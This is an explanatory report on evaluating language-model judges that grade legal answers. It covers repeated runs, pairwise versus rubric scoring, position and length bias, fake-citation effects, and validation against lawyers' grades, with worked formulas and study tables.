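2. **Choose the temperature to suit the number of runs.** Zero is sensible for a single run. For an average of several runs, a temperature of 1 did better in Lail and Markham's test.
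3. **Run a sample several times.** Grade perhaps 50 answers five times each with caching off, and spread the runs over different times of day so that the server's workload varies. Keep the answers and their scores for checking later versions.
4. **Report the spread.** Give the standard deviation of the scores for the same answer and the share of pass-or-fail verdicts that changed. Look at individual rubric items too. If the judge keeps changing its mind about whether "within 30 days" counts as a reasonable period for repaying a loan, the rubric probably needs a clearer rule.
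5. **Average where it matters.** Three runs captured about two thirds of the gain from eight in Lail and Markham's test, so three is a reasonable start. Scripts near the pass mark deserve more, on both sides of it, because rerunning only the failures would give those students extra chances to pass while nobody who passed could fail. If the runs still disagree about whether a student passes, a lawyer should grade the script.

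## Comparing two answers: position bias and what pairwise judgments recover

A law firm choosing between two AI tools needs to know which one gives better answers, and the most direct way to find out is to compare their answers side by side. The firm doesn't need a grade for every answer, whereas an examiner has to give each student a grade that doesn't depend on who else took the exam.

Nagl concludes that pairwise comparison, as developers now use it, suits leaderboards better than exams. Merely preferring one answer to another gives the student no grade, no feedback and no reasons tied to stated criteria. But pairwise comparison did much better than rubrics at ranking answers in the one study where lawyers used both methods on the same legal tasks.

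### Lawyers' choices and lawyers' scores

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey. Fourteen concern litigation and 16 concern business transactions. One task is to chart the harms that a witness described in a deposition, and another is to write an indemnification clause that is more favorable to the client. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, with points for content and style and deductions for faults such as invented or irrelevant material.

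Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers, 50 at each of three quality levels for every task. Prompts for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities, including depth, precision and completeness, set the levels. Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, then judged the answers. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or picked the better answer in each of the three possible pairs, with no ties allowed.

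| Result | Picking the better of two | Scoring with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | .91 | .15 |
| Pairs in the intended order, per lawyer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks with "excellent" above "good" | 25 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Tasks with "good" above "intermediate" | 28 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The .91 correlation makes individual lawyers look more accurate than they were because it pools everyone's choices on a task, with about 17 votes for each pair of levels. If 17 lawyers each choose correctly 67% of the time, independently, their majority is right about 93% of the time. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), Russell Yang pointed out that even lawyers who were right only 51% of the time would approach a correlation of 1 if there were enough of them. For a partner who compares two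 memos once, the 67% is therefore more relevant than the .91, which applies to benchmarks that collect many votes.

Pooling didn't fix the rubric scores. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on a single rubric item, both answers got the same points about three quarters of the time. The items probably asked for content that answers at all three levels tended to include. If so, adding more lawyers wouldn't help, because they would all use a rubric that doesn't measure the difference between levels.

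### The same test with model judges

GPT-5.4 also judged the answers by both methods. The ranking from its choices had an average correlation of .38 with the ranking from the lawyers' choices, and for rubric scores the average was .20. These numbers aren't comparable with .91 and .15, which measure agreement with the intended order. On that measure, GPT-5.4 got .42 for its choices and −.25 for its rubric scores, so it tended to rank the levels backwards when it used the rubric.

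The deductions explain much of this. From the lowest level to the highest, GPT-5.4 awarded an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points but deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0, leaving net scores of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Without the deductions, its scores put "excellent" above "intermediate" in 83% of tasks, compared with 37% with them. The higher-level answers were longer, so GPT-5.4 may have found more to deduct. They may also have contained more errors, in which case the deductions were justified.

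Yang and colleagues tested eight model judges, and all of them recovered the intended order better by comparing answers. The table shows the share of pairs that five of them put in the intended order.

| Grader | Picking the better of two | Scoring with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
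| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8 matched the instructions in a prompt more often than lawyers did, but a related model had followed that prompt, so the result does not show that Claude judges legal work better than lawyers do.

### What the three levels leave open

JudgmentBench's main weakness is that its quality levels came from prompting. A practising lawyer with over 30 years' experience found the differences realistic, but the prompt raised or lowered all six qualities together. In real work, one memo may cover an extra issue while another is better argued, and Nagl notes that rubrics are meant to capture differences in which issues answers cover. Yang and colleagues partly addressed this by having GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs with mixed qualities. Comparing still did better, at 58% against 45%, but no lawyers repeated the test.

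Length is a bigger worry. In 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, the higher-level answer was also longer. Twelve of the lawyers later judged 300 pairs in which the same "excellent" answer was paired with a new, longer answer from a lower level. They chose the "excellent" answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% originally. Some of that drop may be legitimate, since the longer answers may also have contained more useful analysis.

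The most senior lawyers also agreed least with the intended order. Those with at least 20 years' experience picked the higher level 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference could be due to chance. It could also mean that experienced lawyers care about something the prompt didn't vary.

Cope and colleagues found that GPT-5 gained nothing from comparing exam scripts in pairs. This doesn't contradict JudgmentBench, because GPT-5 had the professor's rubric, while the judges in JudgmentBench compared answers without one. Comparison may help most when the rubric leaves out what makes one answer better than another, and a professor's own rubric probably leaves out little of what that professor rewards.

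Comparison could in principle produce a grade too. An examiner could grade a few scripts first, and the judge could compare every other script with them, giving a reason for each criterion. A script that beats one at the pass mark but loses to one with 7 points would get a grade between the two. Nagl lists this kind of anchored comparison as untested.

### Measuring position bias

In any comparison, one answer has to come first in the prompt. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it stands there. To measure it, the developer runs each pair in both orders and counts the reversals, which are pairs where the verdict changes:

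Reversal rate = pairs with a different verdict after the swap / all pairs

A second measure gives the direction of the bias:

Lean = (verdicts for the first answer / all verdicts) − .5

Suppose a judge reverses its verdict on 30 of 100 pairs when the order is swapped, and never declares a tie. The other 70 pairs produce 140 verdicts, and the answer shown first wins half of them, because the same answer wins in both orders. If the judge picks the answer shown first in all 30 reversals, the answer shown first wins 70 + 60 = 130 of the 200 verdicts, and the lean is .15. If the judge picks the answer shown first in 15 reversals and the answer shown second in the other 15, the lean is 0, although the judge reverses just as often.

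A judge can therefore be very inconsistent even if it leans only slightly toward one position overall. In Yagubyan's test of two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini preferred the first answer more often than the second on 17 of 29 questions, a split that could easily be chance. But position had a statistically significant effect on 24 of the 29 questions when each was tested separately. GPT-4o-mini leaned more clearly toward the first answer, preferring it on 21 questions.

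Some reversals are due to chance rather than position. Running each order several times shows how many to expect.

### Early findings

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that most model judges favoured the first answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, showed how much this could change a result. They compared two early chatbots, Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT, on 80 questions, and instructed the judges not to let the order of the answers affect them. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna still won 51.3% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. With ChatGPT as the judge, the bias was larger and favoured the second answer. Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second.

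GPT-4 reversed its verdict on 46.3% of these pairs, but on only 5.0% of pairs comparing Vicuna with Alpaca-13B, a weaker model. The likely reason is that even a slight preference for one position can decide between two similar answers, while a clear difference in quality outweighs it.

The largest study devoted to position bias, Lin Shi, Chiyu Ma and colleagues' *Judging the Judges* (2025), found similar results. It is unrelated to the study of health questions with the same title. It covers 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, 22 tasks and more than 150,000 judgments. The team repeated identical prompts to rule out chance. The bias varied widely between judges, and the same judge could favour the first answer on one task and the second on another. The bias depended strongly on the gap in quality between the answers and only a little on the length of the texts.

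That last finding is less solid than it sounds, because Lin Shi and colleagues calculated the quality gap from the judges' own verdicts:

Win rate = (consistent wins + ½ × (ties + reversals)) / pairs

Gap = |win rate − ½|

If a judge reverses its verdict every time the two answers swap order, the win rate is exactly ½ and the gap is zero, however different the answers are. Frequent reversals therefore shrink the measured gap, and part of the relationship between reversals and the gap comes from how the gap is calculated.

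### Contradictions between close answers

A better test fixes how similar the answers are before any judge sees them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with SAGE, a test that has two sets of six answers for each of 650 general questions. The easy set comes from six models of very different strength, and the hard set comes entirely from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Thirteen judges compared all 15 pairs in each set in both orders. The table gives the share of pairs with contradictory verdicts.

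| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Graduate students | 14.5% | 33.2% |

Every judge contradicted itself far more often on the hard set. The figures include milder cases, such as a tie in one order and a win in the other, and some random variation, since the models ran at their default temperatures. The students' row also includes ordinary disagreement between people, because Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different students to stop them from remembering their first verdict.

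Single-answer scoring didn't resolve the close cases either. When Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same answers one at a time, the verdicts based on its scores matched those from its comparisons for 68.5% of pairs in the easy set and 32.5% in the hard set. Tied scores may account for part of the disagreement.

Feng and colleagues had judges write a rubric once for each question and use it for every pair, which cut contradictions by 16.1%. They think judges otherwise change their criteria from one pair to the next. A rubric written by a lawyer should prevent this at least as well, although they didn't test one.

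More reasoning has had mixed effects. In SAGE, a judge model with adjustable reasoning became somewhat more consistent at higher settings. But when Wang, Zhang and Choi asked older judge models to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, they found more cases of extreme position bias than without the explanation.

Among newer judges, position bias ranges from negligible to serious. Norman and colleagues measured how strongly 21 judges favored one position on MT-Bench, regardless of which one. The bias was .004 for Claude Opus 4.6, .038 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and .083 for GPT-5.4. Two models from the same family can differ widely, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at .002 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at .125.

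None of these reversal rates come from legal answers. Yang and colleagues report no swap test for their judges, which include GPT-5.4. Nagl's table of automatic legal graders lists how well each one agreed with people, but not reversal rates. The leading models often write legal answers of similar quality, so SAGE's hard set may be the better guide to the reversal rates to expect on a legal benchmark.

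### The order swap and its ties

The standard remedy is the order swap that Hu and colleagues used. An answer must win in both orders to count as the winner, and a reversal counts as a draw. This rule is sensible because a reversal gives no reason to prefer either answer, but a reversal doesn't show that the answers are equally good, which matters when the developer reports the results. Suppose model X wins 45 of 100 pairs in both orders, loses 25 in both orders, and the judge reverses on the other 30. The last two rows of the table assume that the judge picked the first answer in all 30 reversals.

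| What the developer reports | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Wins in both orders | 45% | 25% |
| "Unbeaten" (wins plus draws) | 75% | 55% |
| Half a win for each draw | 60% | 40% |
| Wins among the 70 consistent pairs | 64% | 36% |
| Wins in a single run with X first | 75% | 25% |
| Wins in a single run with Y first | 45% | 55% |

If the developer had tested only one order, they could have reported a large win for X or a narrow win for Y, depending on which order they used. Choosing the order at random for each pair would give X about 60 wins, usually between 55 and 65, but would hide the judge's inconsistency.

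Of the 75 points in the unbeaten rate, 30 come from pairs where the judge contradicted itself. Model Y is unbeaten in 55% of the same pairs. An even worse judge, one that always picked the first answer, would reverse on every pair and raise both rates to 100%. Hu and colleagues' unbeaten rate of over 75% against GPT-4o has the same weakness, because their draws include reversals.

A clearer report lists wins, losses, reversals and true ties separately, where a true tie means the judge calls the answers equal in both orders. The developer also has to decide beforehand how to count a win in one order and a tie in the other. For the 100 pairs, the useful comparison is 45 wins against 25 losses. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven among 70 consistent verdicts would occur about 2% of the time, so X is probably better by this judge's standards.

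Swapping the order doubles the number of runs, but a developer who already planned several runs can split them between the two orders without adding any. Wang, Li and colleagues compared six runs in one order with three runs in each order. With both orders, GPT-4's agreement with the human majority rose from 60.9% to 62.5%, and ChatGPT's rose from 55.6% to 58.7%. These gains are small for a test with 80 questions, though both are in the expected direction.

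Inconsistent pairs are also good ones for lawyers to review. Wang, Li and colleagues took the 20% of questions where GPT-4's verdicts varied most and replaced its verdicts with the human majority's. Overall agreement with the human majority rose from 62.5% to 73.8%. Part of that gain was automatic, since the human majority was also the answer key. But a gain of 11 points from 20% of the questions means that GPT-4 had been wrong on more than half of them, compared with 37.5% overall.

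Swapping the order of the answers removes only the effect of position. A judge that prefers its own writing will pick the same answer in both orders, and that answer will be counted as a consistent win. This preference is often stronger in pairwise comparison.

### Order in single-answer scoring

A judge that scores only one answer can't favour an answer for its position, but the order of items in its prompt may still affect the scores. If the judge marks all ten items of the loan rubric in one reply, its earlier verdicts may influence the later ones. After giving full points for the advice on repayment, it might read the advice on interest more generously. Human graders do something similar, and Yang and colleagues cite research on this "halo effect", in which an overall impression influences the scores for individual criteria.

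Marking each item in a separate request prevents one verdict from influencing the next, but the judge has to read the whole script ten times. An option that takes less computation is to shuffle the items between repeated runs and average the results. Items that depend on an earlier part of the answer, such as those involving follow-on errors, should stay together.

If the prompt puts the reference answer before the student's, the judge might penalize a sound alternative solution for departing from the reference. This is only a guess, but the developer can easily test it by scoring 50 answers with the reference in each position and checking whether the scores differ by more than they do between two runs of the same prompt. The same test works for the order of the criteria.

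Scripts can also influence one another. Nagl cites research showing that human graders are drawn towards a grade they have already seen. A judge that marks 30 scripts in one conversation has every earlier grade in its context, so each script should get a separate request.

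## Length, polish and citations: features that can raise a score without better law

Swapping the order of two answers cancels the effect of their position, but it can't reveal a judge's bias toward length, headings, a confident tone or citations, because those features stay with each answer.

### Length and completeness

Length bias is the tendency to score longer answers higher than their content justifies. Suppose a client asks whether they can demand a loan back and whether they can charge interest. An answer that covers both questions will usually be longer than one that covers only repayment, and it deserves a higher score. An answer that explains the repayment rule three times is also longer, but the repetition deserves no extra credit.

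A general criterion such as completeness makes it hard to separate useful advice from length, because a lawyer can nearly always add something. An answer about the loan could also discuss evidence, court fees and what happens if the friend goes bankrupt. A judge that gives this answer a higher score may be rewarding useful advice or just the extra paragraphs. A task-specific rubric narrows the problem by listing the issues that earn points.

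Agreement with human graders doesn't prove that a model judge is free of these biases either. Nagl cites studies in which law school grades rose with the answer's length and use of legal jargon. Some of the higher grades were presumably deserved, since students who know more have more to write. But a developer who tunes a judge to match professors' grades may also teach it their preference for long answers.

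### From repeated lists to padded answers

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested length bias by repeating items in answers that contained lists. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the repetitive version more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 less than 10%.

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, looked at ordinary answers. GPT-4 almost always preferred the longer of two pieces of creative writing when the difference in length was large. That could have been fair, so they turned to pairs of conversations for which people had already chosen the better one, and compared two error rates:

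Length bias = (judge's error rate when people chose the shorter text) − (judge's error rate when people chose the longer text)

A judge that disagrees with people on 45% of the first group and 15% of the second has a bias of .30. GPT-4's bias was .328 and GPT-3.5's was .428. The measure treats the human choice as correct, so it doesn't count any length bias that people share with the judge.

Soumik (2026), another study called *Judging the Judges*, built pairs of answers that should tie, so it didn't need to rely on human choices. A model expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts. In other pairs, one answer had headings, lists and bold type while the other gave the same content in plain prose. The table gives the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other, so an unbiased judge would score 0.

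| Judge | Longer answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +.44 | +.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +.40 | +.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +.24 | +.72 |
| GPT-4o | −.04 | +.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −.12 | +.68 |

Three judges clearly favoured padding. Claude slightly preferred the shorter answer, but with only 50 pairs that may be chance. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. Every judge preferred the full version at least 88% of the time, so even those that favoured padding could recognise real completeness.

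Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges on MT-Bench. The largest value was .010, and 17 judges were below .005. The judges included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the same models can look neutral in one test and biased in another. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but a likely reason for the difference is that MT-Bench answers usually differ in quality, so length has less effect on the judgment. Norman and colleagues warn against applying the result to other rubrics and tasks.

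*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) also reports a small length effect. Two small, locally run judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. Their scores correlated with length at .091 and −.108, compared with .159 for the average of nine human graders. Controlling for length barely changed the judges' agreement with those graders. But the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, and half had no more than 77 characters. The longest had 365, about the length of a short paragraph, so the test can't show how these judges would handle three pages of padding in a legal opinion.

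### When a feature overturns a correct verdict

A model judge can pick the wrong answer because it lacks legal knowledge or because it favors long answers. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by counting only pairs of answers that the judge first ranked correctly. A model then rewrote both answers, adding a feature such as length or citations to the worse answer and removing it from the better one. The table gives the share of correct verdicts that became wrong.

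| Judge | Length | Citations | Formatting | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 3.1% | 22.1% | 5.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 5.8% | 12.2% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 10.6% | 17.6% | 11.6% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 5.6% | 13.7% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.2% | 12.9% | 22.4% | 17.7% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 51.2% | 62.5% | 53.2% | 68.4% |

Prometheus 2 was trained specifically for grading but was by far the easiest of these judges to mislead. Zhou and colleagues credit strong reasoning for the better results, but the version of Kimi K2 they used doesn't reason at length and did about as well as the reasoning models.

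These percentages overstate the bias of the better judges, because some verdicts on close pairs would change anyway. Across all 12 features in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, a net loss of 93 out of 4,504.

The length figures are also uncertain because of how Zhou and colleagues filtered the pairs. Shortening the better answer may have removed something useful, so they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to discard pairs in which that answer no longer seemed better, which left 291 of the 500 length pairs. But Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured padded answers in Soumik's test, so it may have discarded some of the pairs most likely to fool a judge.

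### Predicting the result at equal length

A developer who can't remove length bias from a judge can try to correct for it in the results. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* for a benchmark of 805 general instructions, in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. When they told the baseline model, a version of GPT-4, to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%.

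Their correction asks how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. They first fit a formula to the judge's verdicts:

P(win) = logistic(M + L × tanh(d / s) + Q)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. M is the general difference in quality between the model and the baseline, and Q adjusts for the particular question. d is the difference in length, and s is the standard deviation of those differences across the benchmark. L measures how strongly length affects the verdicts. The tanh function levels off, so the first 200 extra words count for more than the next 200.

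The second step sets d to zero, which removes the length term, and averages the predicted probabilities over all the questions:

Corrected win rate = average of logistic(M + Q)

Suppose the fit for a legal benchmark gives M = −.2 and L = .8. On one question, Q is 0, the model's answer is 300 words longer than the baseline's, and s is also 300. The length term is .8 × tanh(300/300), or .61, so the predicted chance of a win is logistic(−.2 + .61), or 60%. At equal length it is logistic(−.2), or 45%, which makes the model more likely to lose than win.

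With the correction, the GPT-4 baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% with concise answers to 51.6% with detailed ones. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous answers, rose from .94 to .98. But Claude 2.1's win rate still rose from 18.2% with concise answers to 30.3% with detailed ones, though some of that rise may reflect better answers.

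The correction can also create a loophole. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only the strong answers that were about as long as the baseline's. The formula attributed the losses to length, so the win rate rose from 3.7% before correction to 25.9% after it. Limiting the size of L reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

For legal answers, the main problem is again that more complete answers tend to be longer. If one model wins because it deals with both repayment and interest, the correction may take away credit it earned. Dubois and colleagues point out that the formula can include other features. A legal benchmark could add a term for the number of rubric issues each answer covers and keep that term when it sets the length difference to zero. This should separate coverage from padding better, although nobody in these studies has tried it on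 law.

The method needs many comparisons and corrects a model's average. It can't show whether one student's long script deserved its grade.

### Formatting and polish

Formatting affected four of the five judges in Soumik's main comparison more than length did, counting only preferences for the added feature. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B. Two people who looked at 30 of the pairs preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Readability therefore probably explains only part of those judges' preference. Asking for step-by-step analysis before the verdict reduced the bias from .76 to .60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from .68 to .49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

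A program can convert all answers to plain text before the judge scores their legal content. If headings matter, as they may in a long memo for a client, the rubric can have a separate item for layout, which the judge scores from the formatted original.

### Citations that look real

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested whether invented references sway a language model acting as a judge. The judge compared two answers, then compared them again after a model had added a fake citation to one. The researchers also measured how often each judge repeated its verdict when nothing changed, because the judges ran at a temperature of 0.7, where verdicts can vary by chance.

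| Judge | Same verdict with a fake citation | Same verdict with no change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.2% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2 72B | 77.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 92.5% |
| GLM-4 | 79.6% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.6% | 85.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 86.5% | 91.5% |

The fake citation clearly affected ChatGPT and GPT-4o. GPT-4-Turbo changed almost as many verdicts when it judged unchanged answers again, so its result shows little bias. This comparison is rough because the citation test used 150 pairs and the repeat test used 439. Invented books and quotations had more influence than invented web links, and the judges praised answers in their explanations for having citations.

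These are old models, and the newer ones in Zhou and colleagues' test were mostly not swayed by added citations. But both studies treat citations as decoration that a good judge should ignore, whereas a model grading legal answers has to consider them because the authority for a claim is part of the answer.

An invented case has party names, a court, a year and a page number, just like a real one. It can also fit the question better, since a model can invent a ruling on exactly the client's facts, while a real precedent usually differs in some way. A grading model that sees only the text may therefore rate the invented case as more persuasive. The 4-2-2 rubric makes this worse because it rewards an apt article even if it is invented. A separate rubric item for real authority lets a program check the citation first.

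### Agreement on a polished mistake

The judges on a panel may share biases, including one toward polished writing. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score 32 models' answers to 100 writing tasks at 11 temperatures. The judges ranked the models almost identically (rank correlation of .99), but their scores for individual answers had an average correlation of .72.

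One task asked for a pitch to investors in a Chinese education company. The answer forecast fast growth from after-school tutoring, a business model a lawyer would have rejected because China had banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects in 2021. Gemini gave the answer 9.9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and confident projections. Claude gave it 9.3.

Song and colleagues then had each judge write down background knowledge on the subject, list its likely biases and write its own rubric before scoring. Claude's score for the pitch fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7, but Gemini's score stayed at 9.9, and it described the answer as turning the policy into an advantage. Asking a judge to recall the law evidently doesn't guarantee that the judge will apply it. A rubric item that requires the answer to recognise the ban would be safer.

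The extra steps reduced the judges' overall agreement, from .64 to .43 on one model's answers and from .67 to .53 on another's. Song and colleagues conclude that much of the original agreement came from shared reliance on surface features such as fluency and formatting. The pitch supports this, but agreement may also have dropped because each judge was now using a different rubric. Sharing only the names of five scoring categories, with no added knowledge, restored 62% of the total agreement. Agreement rose on education and academic tasks, where shared professional standards may have helped.

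The difference between .99 and .72 could also arise without bias, because the rankings use averages over 100 tasks and those averages ranged from 1.2 to 7.8. The .72 is the relevant figure for a student.

### Changing one feature at a time

Nagl recommends tests in which the developer changes one feature of an answer, grades it again and compares the change in score with a limit set beforehand. Without that limit, it's too easy to justify an unexpected extra point.

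The starting answer should have room to gain points, because a perfect score can't reveal that padding helps. This answer to the question about the loan and the unsold flat gets 10 of 12 points under the task-specific rubric, since it cites no articles:

"You can ask for the money now. Your friend may never sell the flat, so his promise didn't set a repayment date. You should give him a reasonable period to pay. You can't charge interest for the past year, because you never agreed on any. You could write to him and ask for the 50,000 yuan within 30 days."

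| Variant | What changes | Permitted score |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Repeats the advice and adds general remarks about lending to friends | 10 |
| Paraphrase | Gives the same advice and reasons in other words | 10 |
| Formatting | Adds headings and bullet points | 10 |
| Invented citation | Cites Article 1302 for the rule on interest | 8 |
| Removed reason | Leaves out that the friend may never sell the flat | 8 |
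| Defensible alternative | Treats the sale as the repayment date, explains why and advises waiting | 10 |

Removing a reason is an essential part of the test, because a judge that gave every answer 10 points would pass the padding, paraphrase and formatting tests but fail this one. A stricter version replaces the reason with filler of the same length, so the judge can't detect the loss from the word count.

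A lawyer should check the variants before the judge model grades them. A model asked to pad an answer may add a useful point, and a paraphrase that changes "may" to "must" changes the answer's statement of the law. Text inside an answer can also influence the judge model for reasons unrelated to legal merit.

The developer should also allow for ordinary variation between runs. If repeated scores for the same version have a standard deviation of .6 and each version is graded five times, the difference between two versions has a standard error of .38. A two-point change would stand out, but a half-point change could be noise. With 20 starting answers and the same number of runs per version, the standard error of the average change falls to about .08. The developer should also look at the individual answers, because if padding raises one answer by two points and lowers another by two, the changes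 cancel out in the average.

When a variant fails, the scores for each item help locate the problem. If padding earns points for "suggests a next step", for example, the judge may be counting any closing paragraph as a suggestion, and the item needs to define a suitable step.

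## Testing the grader against lawyers

Lawyers have to grade some of the same answers as the model to show whether its grades match theirs. Tests that change one feature at a time can only show narrower things, such as that the model ignores padding or notices a missing reason.

### Sampling and blind grading

1. Draw answers at random from those the judge will actually grade, across as many questions as possible. If the judge will help decide who passes, add extra answers near the pass mark.
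2. Have at least three lawyers grade every answer with the judge's rubric. They shouldn't see the judge's scores, one another's scores or the name of the model that wrote the answer.
3. Compare the judge with the lawyers and the lawyers with one another, using the same statistic.
4. Let the lawyers discuss the largest differences only after all the grades are final, to find out whether the judge, a lawyer or the rubric was at fault.
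5. Keep the graded answers and repeat the comparison whenever the model, the prompt or the rubric changes.

Blind grading matters because, in research that Nagl cites, people who graded an answer second agreed more with the first grade when they could see it. A lawyer who reviews and approves the model's grades is therefore a much weaker check than one who grades from scratch.

The number of questions matters as well as the number of answers, because a hundred answers to two questions test only two rubrics.

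A developer who adjusts the prompt until the judge matches the lawyers needs to run the final test on answers not used for tuning. Nagl recommends splitting the data by question if the developer wants to make a claim about new exams. With ten questions, for example, the developer could tune the prompt on six and test it on the other four. A professor who needs the judge for only one exam can split by exam script, because the rubric will stay the same.

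A judge tuned on old exams may do worse on new ones, as happened with models that took the Polish procurement exam. Karp and colleagues tuned their systems on five past exams with satisfactory results, but none of their models then passed the written part of the real exam.

### The alternative annotator test

A correlation or a kappa doesn't show how much agreement is enough for a judge to stand in for a lawyer. Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed a test for this in 2025, called the alternative annotator test. (An annotator is someone who labels or scores items for a study.) It measures whether the judge matches the other lawyers about as well as the lawyer it would replace:

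1. Leave out one of the lawyers.
2. For each answer, measure how far the judge's score is from the remaining lawyers' scores, and how far the left-out lawyer's score is from them. Whichever is closer wins that answer, and a tie counts as a win for both.
3. Calculate the share of answers that each of them wins. The judge may win somewhat fewer than the lawyer, because it is cheaper. The suggested allowance is .2 when the annotators are experts, or 20 percentage points.
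4. Test whether the judge's shortfall is smaller than this allowance by more than chance would explain.
5. Repeat the steps with each of the other lawyers left out, and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the lawyers.

Suppose lawyers A, B and C give a German exam script 5, 8 and 9 points, and the judge gives it 10. The table shows the distances, calculated as the square root of the average squared difference.

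| Lawyer left out | Judge's distance from the other two | Lawyer's distance from the other two | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (5 points) | 1.6 | 3.5 | Judge |
| B (8 points) | 3.6 | 2.2 | Lawyer |
| C (9 points) | 3.8 | 2.9 | Lawyer |

The judge beats only lawyer A, whose grade is far from the others. One script is too few to support a conclusion, and even 50 aren't many. If there are no ties, the judge has to win at least 26 of 50 answers to succeed against a lawyer at the usual 5% significance level. That is more than half, despite the allowance, because the result is so uncertain with few answers. With 300 answers, winning 45% is enough. The correction in the last step raises both thresholds a little.

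The legal example is LEXam, a benchmark built from 340 Swiss law exams. Its judge compares models' answers with professors' reference answers. According to Nagl, the judge passed the test against three experts, whose own grades agreed with one another at a quadratic weighted kappa of .49.

That is a fairly low bar. If the lawyers' grades have a variance of V and a reliability of r, the average squared difference between two lawyers' grades for the same script is:

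2 × (1 − r) × V

A judge that gave every script the average grade without reading any would have an average squared difference of V from a lawyer. Two lawyers differ from each other by the same amount when r is .5. Among graders who agree as little as LEXam's experts, such a judge would therefore be about as close to the others as a real expert. Nothing suggests that LEXam's judge works this way, but a developer who reports a pass should also report kappa, which would be 0 for a judge that never varied its grade.

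### Correlations on Chinese practice tasks

Shi and colleagues tested three candidate judges for PLawBench on its three kinds of task. For case analysis, they used a random tenth of the questions, each answered by a randomly chosen model. For drafting, they used ten complaints and ten statements of defence. For consultation, in which the model must ask a client the right follow-up questions, they used 20 cases and four models. At least three legal experts scored each answer. The table gives the Pearson correlations between the judges' scores and the experts'.

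| Judge | Case analysis | Drafting | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | .81 | .72 | .86 |
| GPT-5.1 | .81 | .71 | .47 |
| Qwen3-Max | .61 | .75 | .85 |

They chose Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. GPT-5.1 was just as good at grading case analysis but much worse at grading consultation, so a judge that works for one kind of legal task still needs testing on others.

The experts' own scores correlated with their group's average at .84 to .88. Each expert's score is part of that average, which inflates these correlations and makes Gemini look slightly worse than an expert by comparison. If three equally good experts each correlate at .86 with their joint average, any two of them correlate at only about .61, and a fourth equally good expert would correlate with the average at about .71. Measured against that figure, Gemini did at least as well as another expert would on all three tasks.

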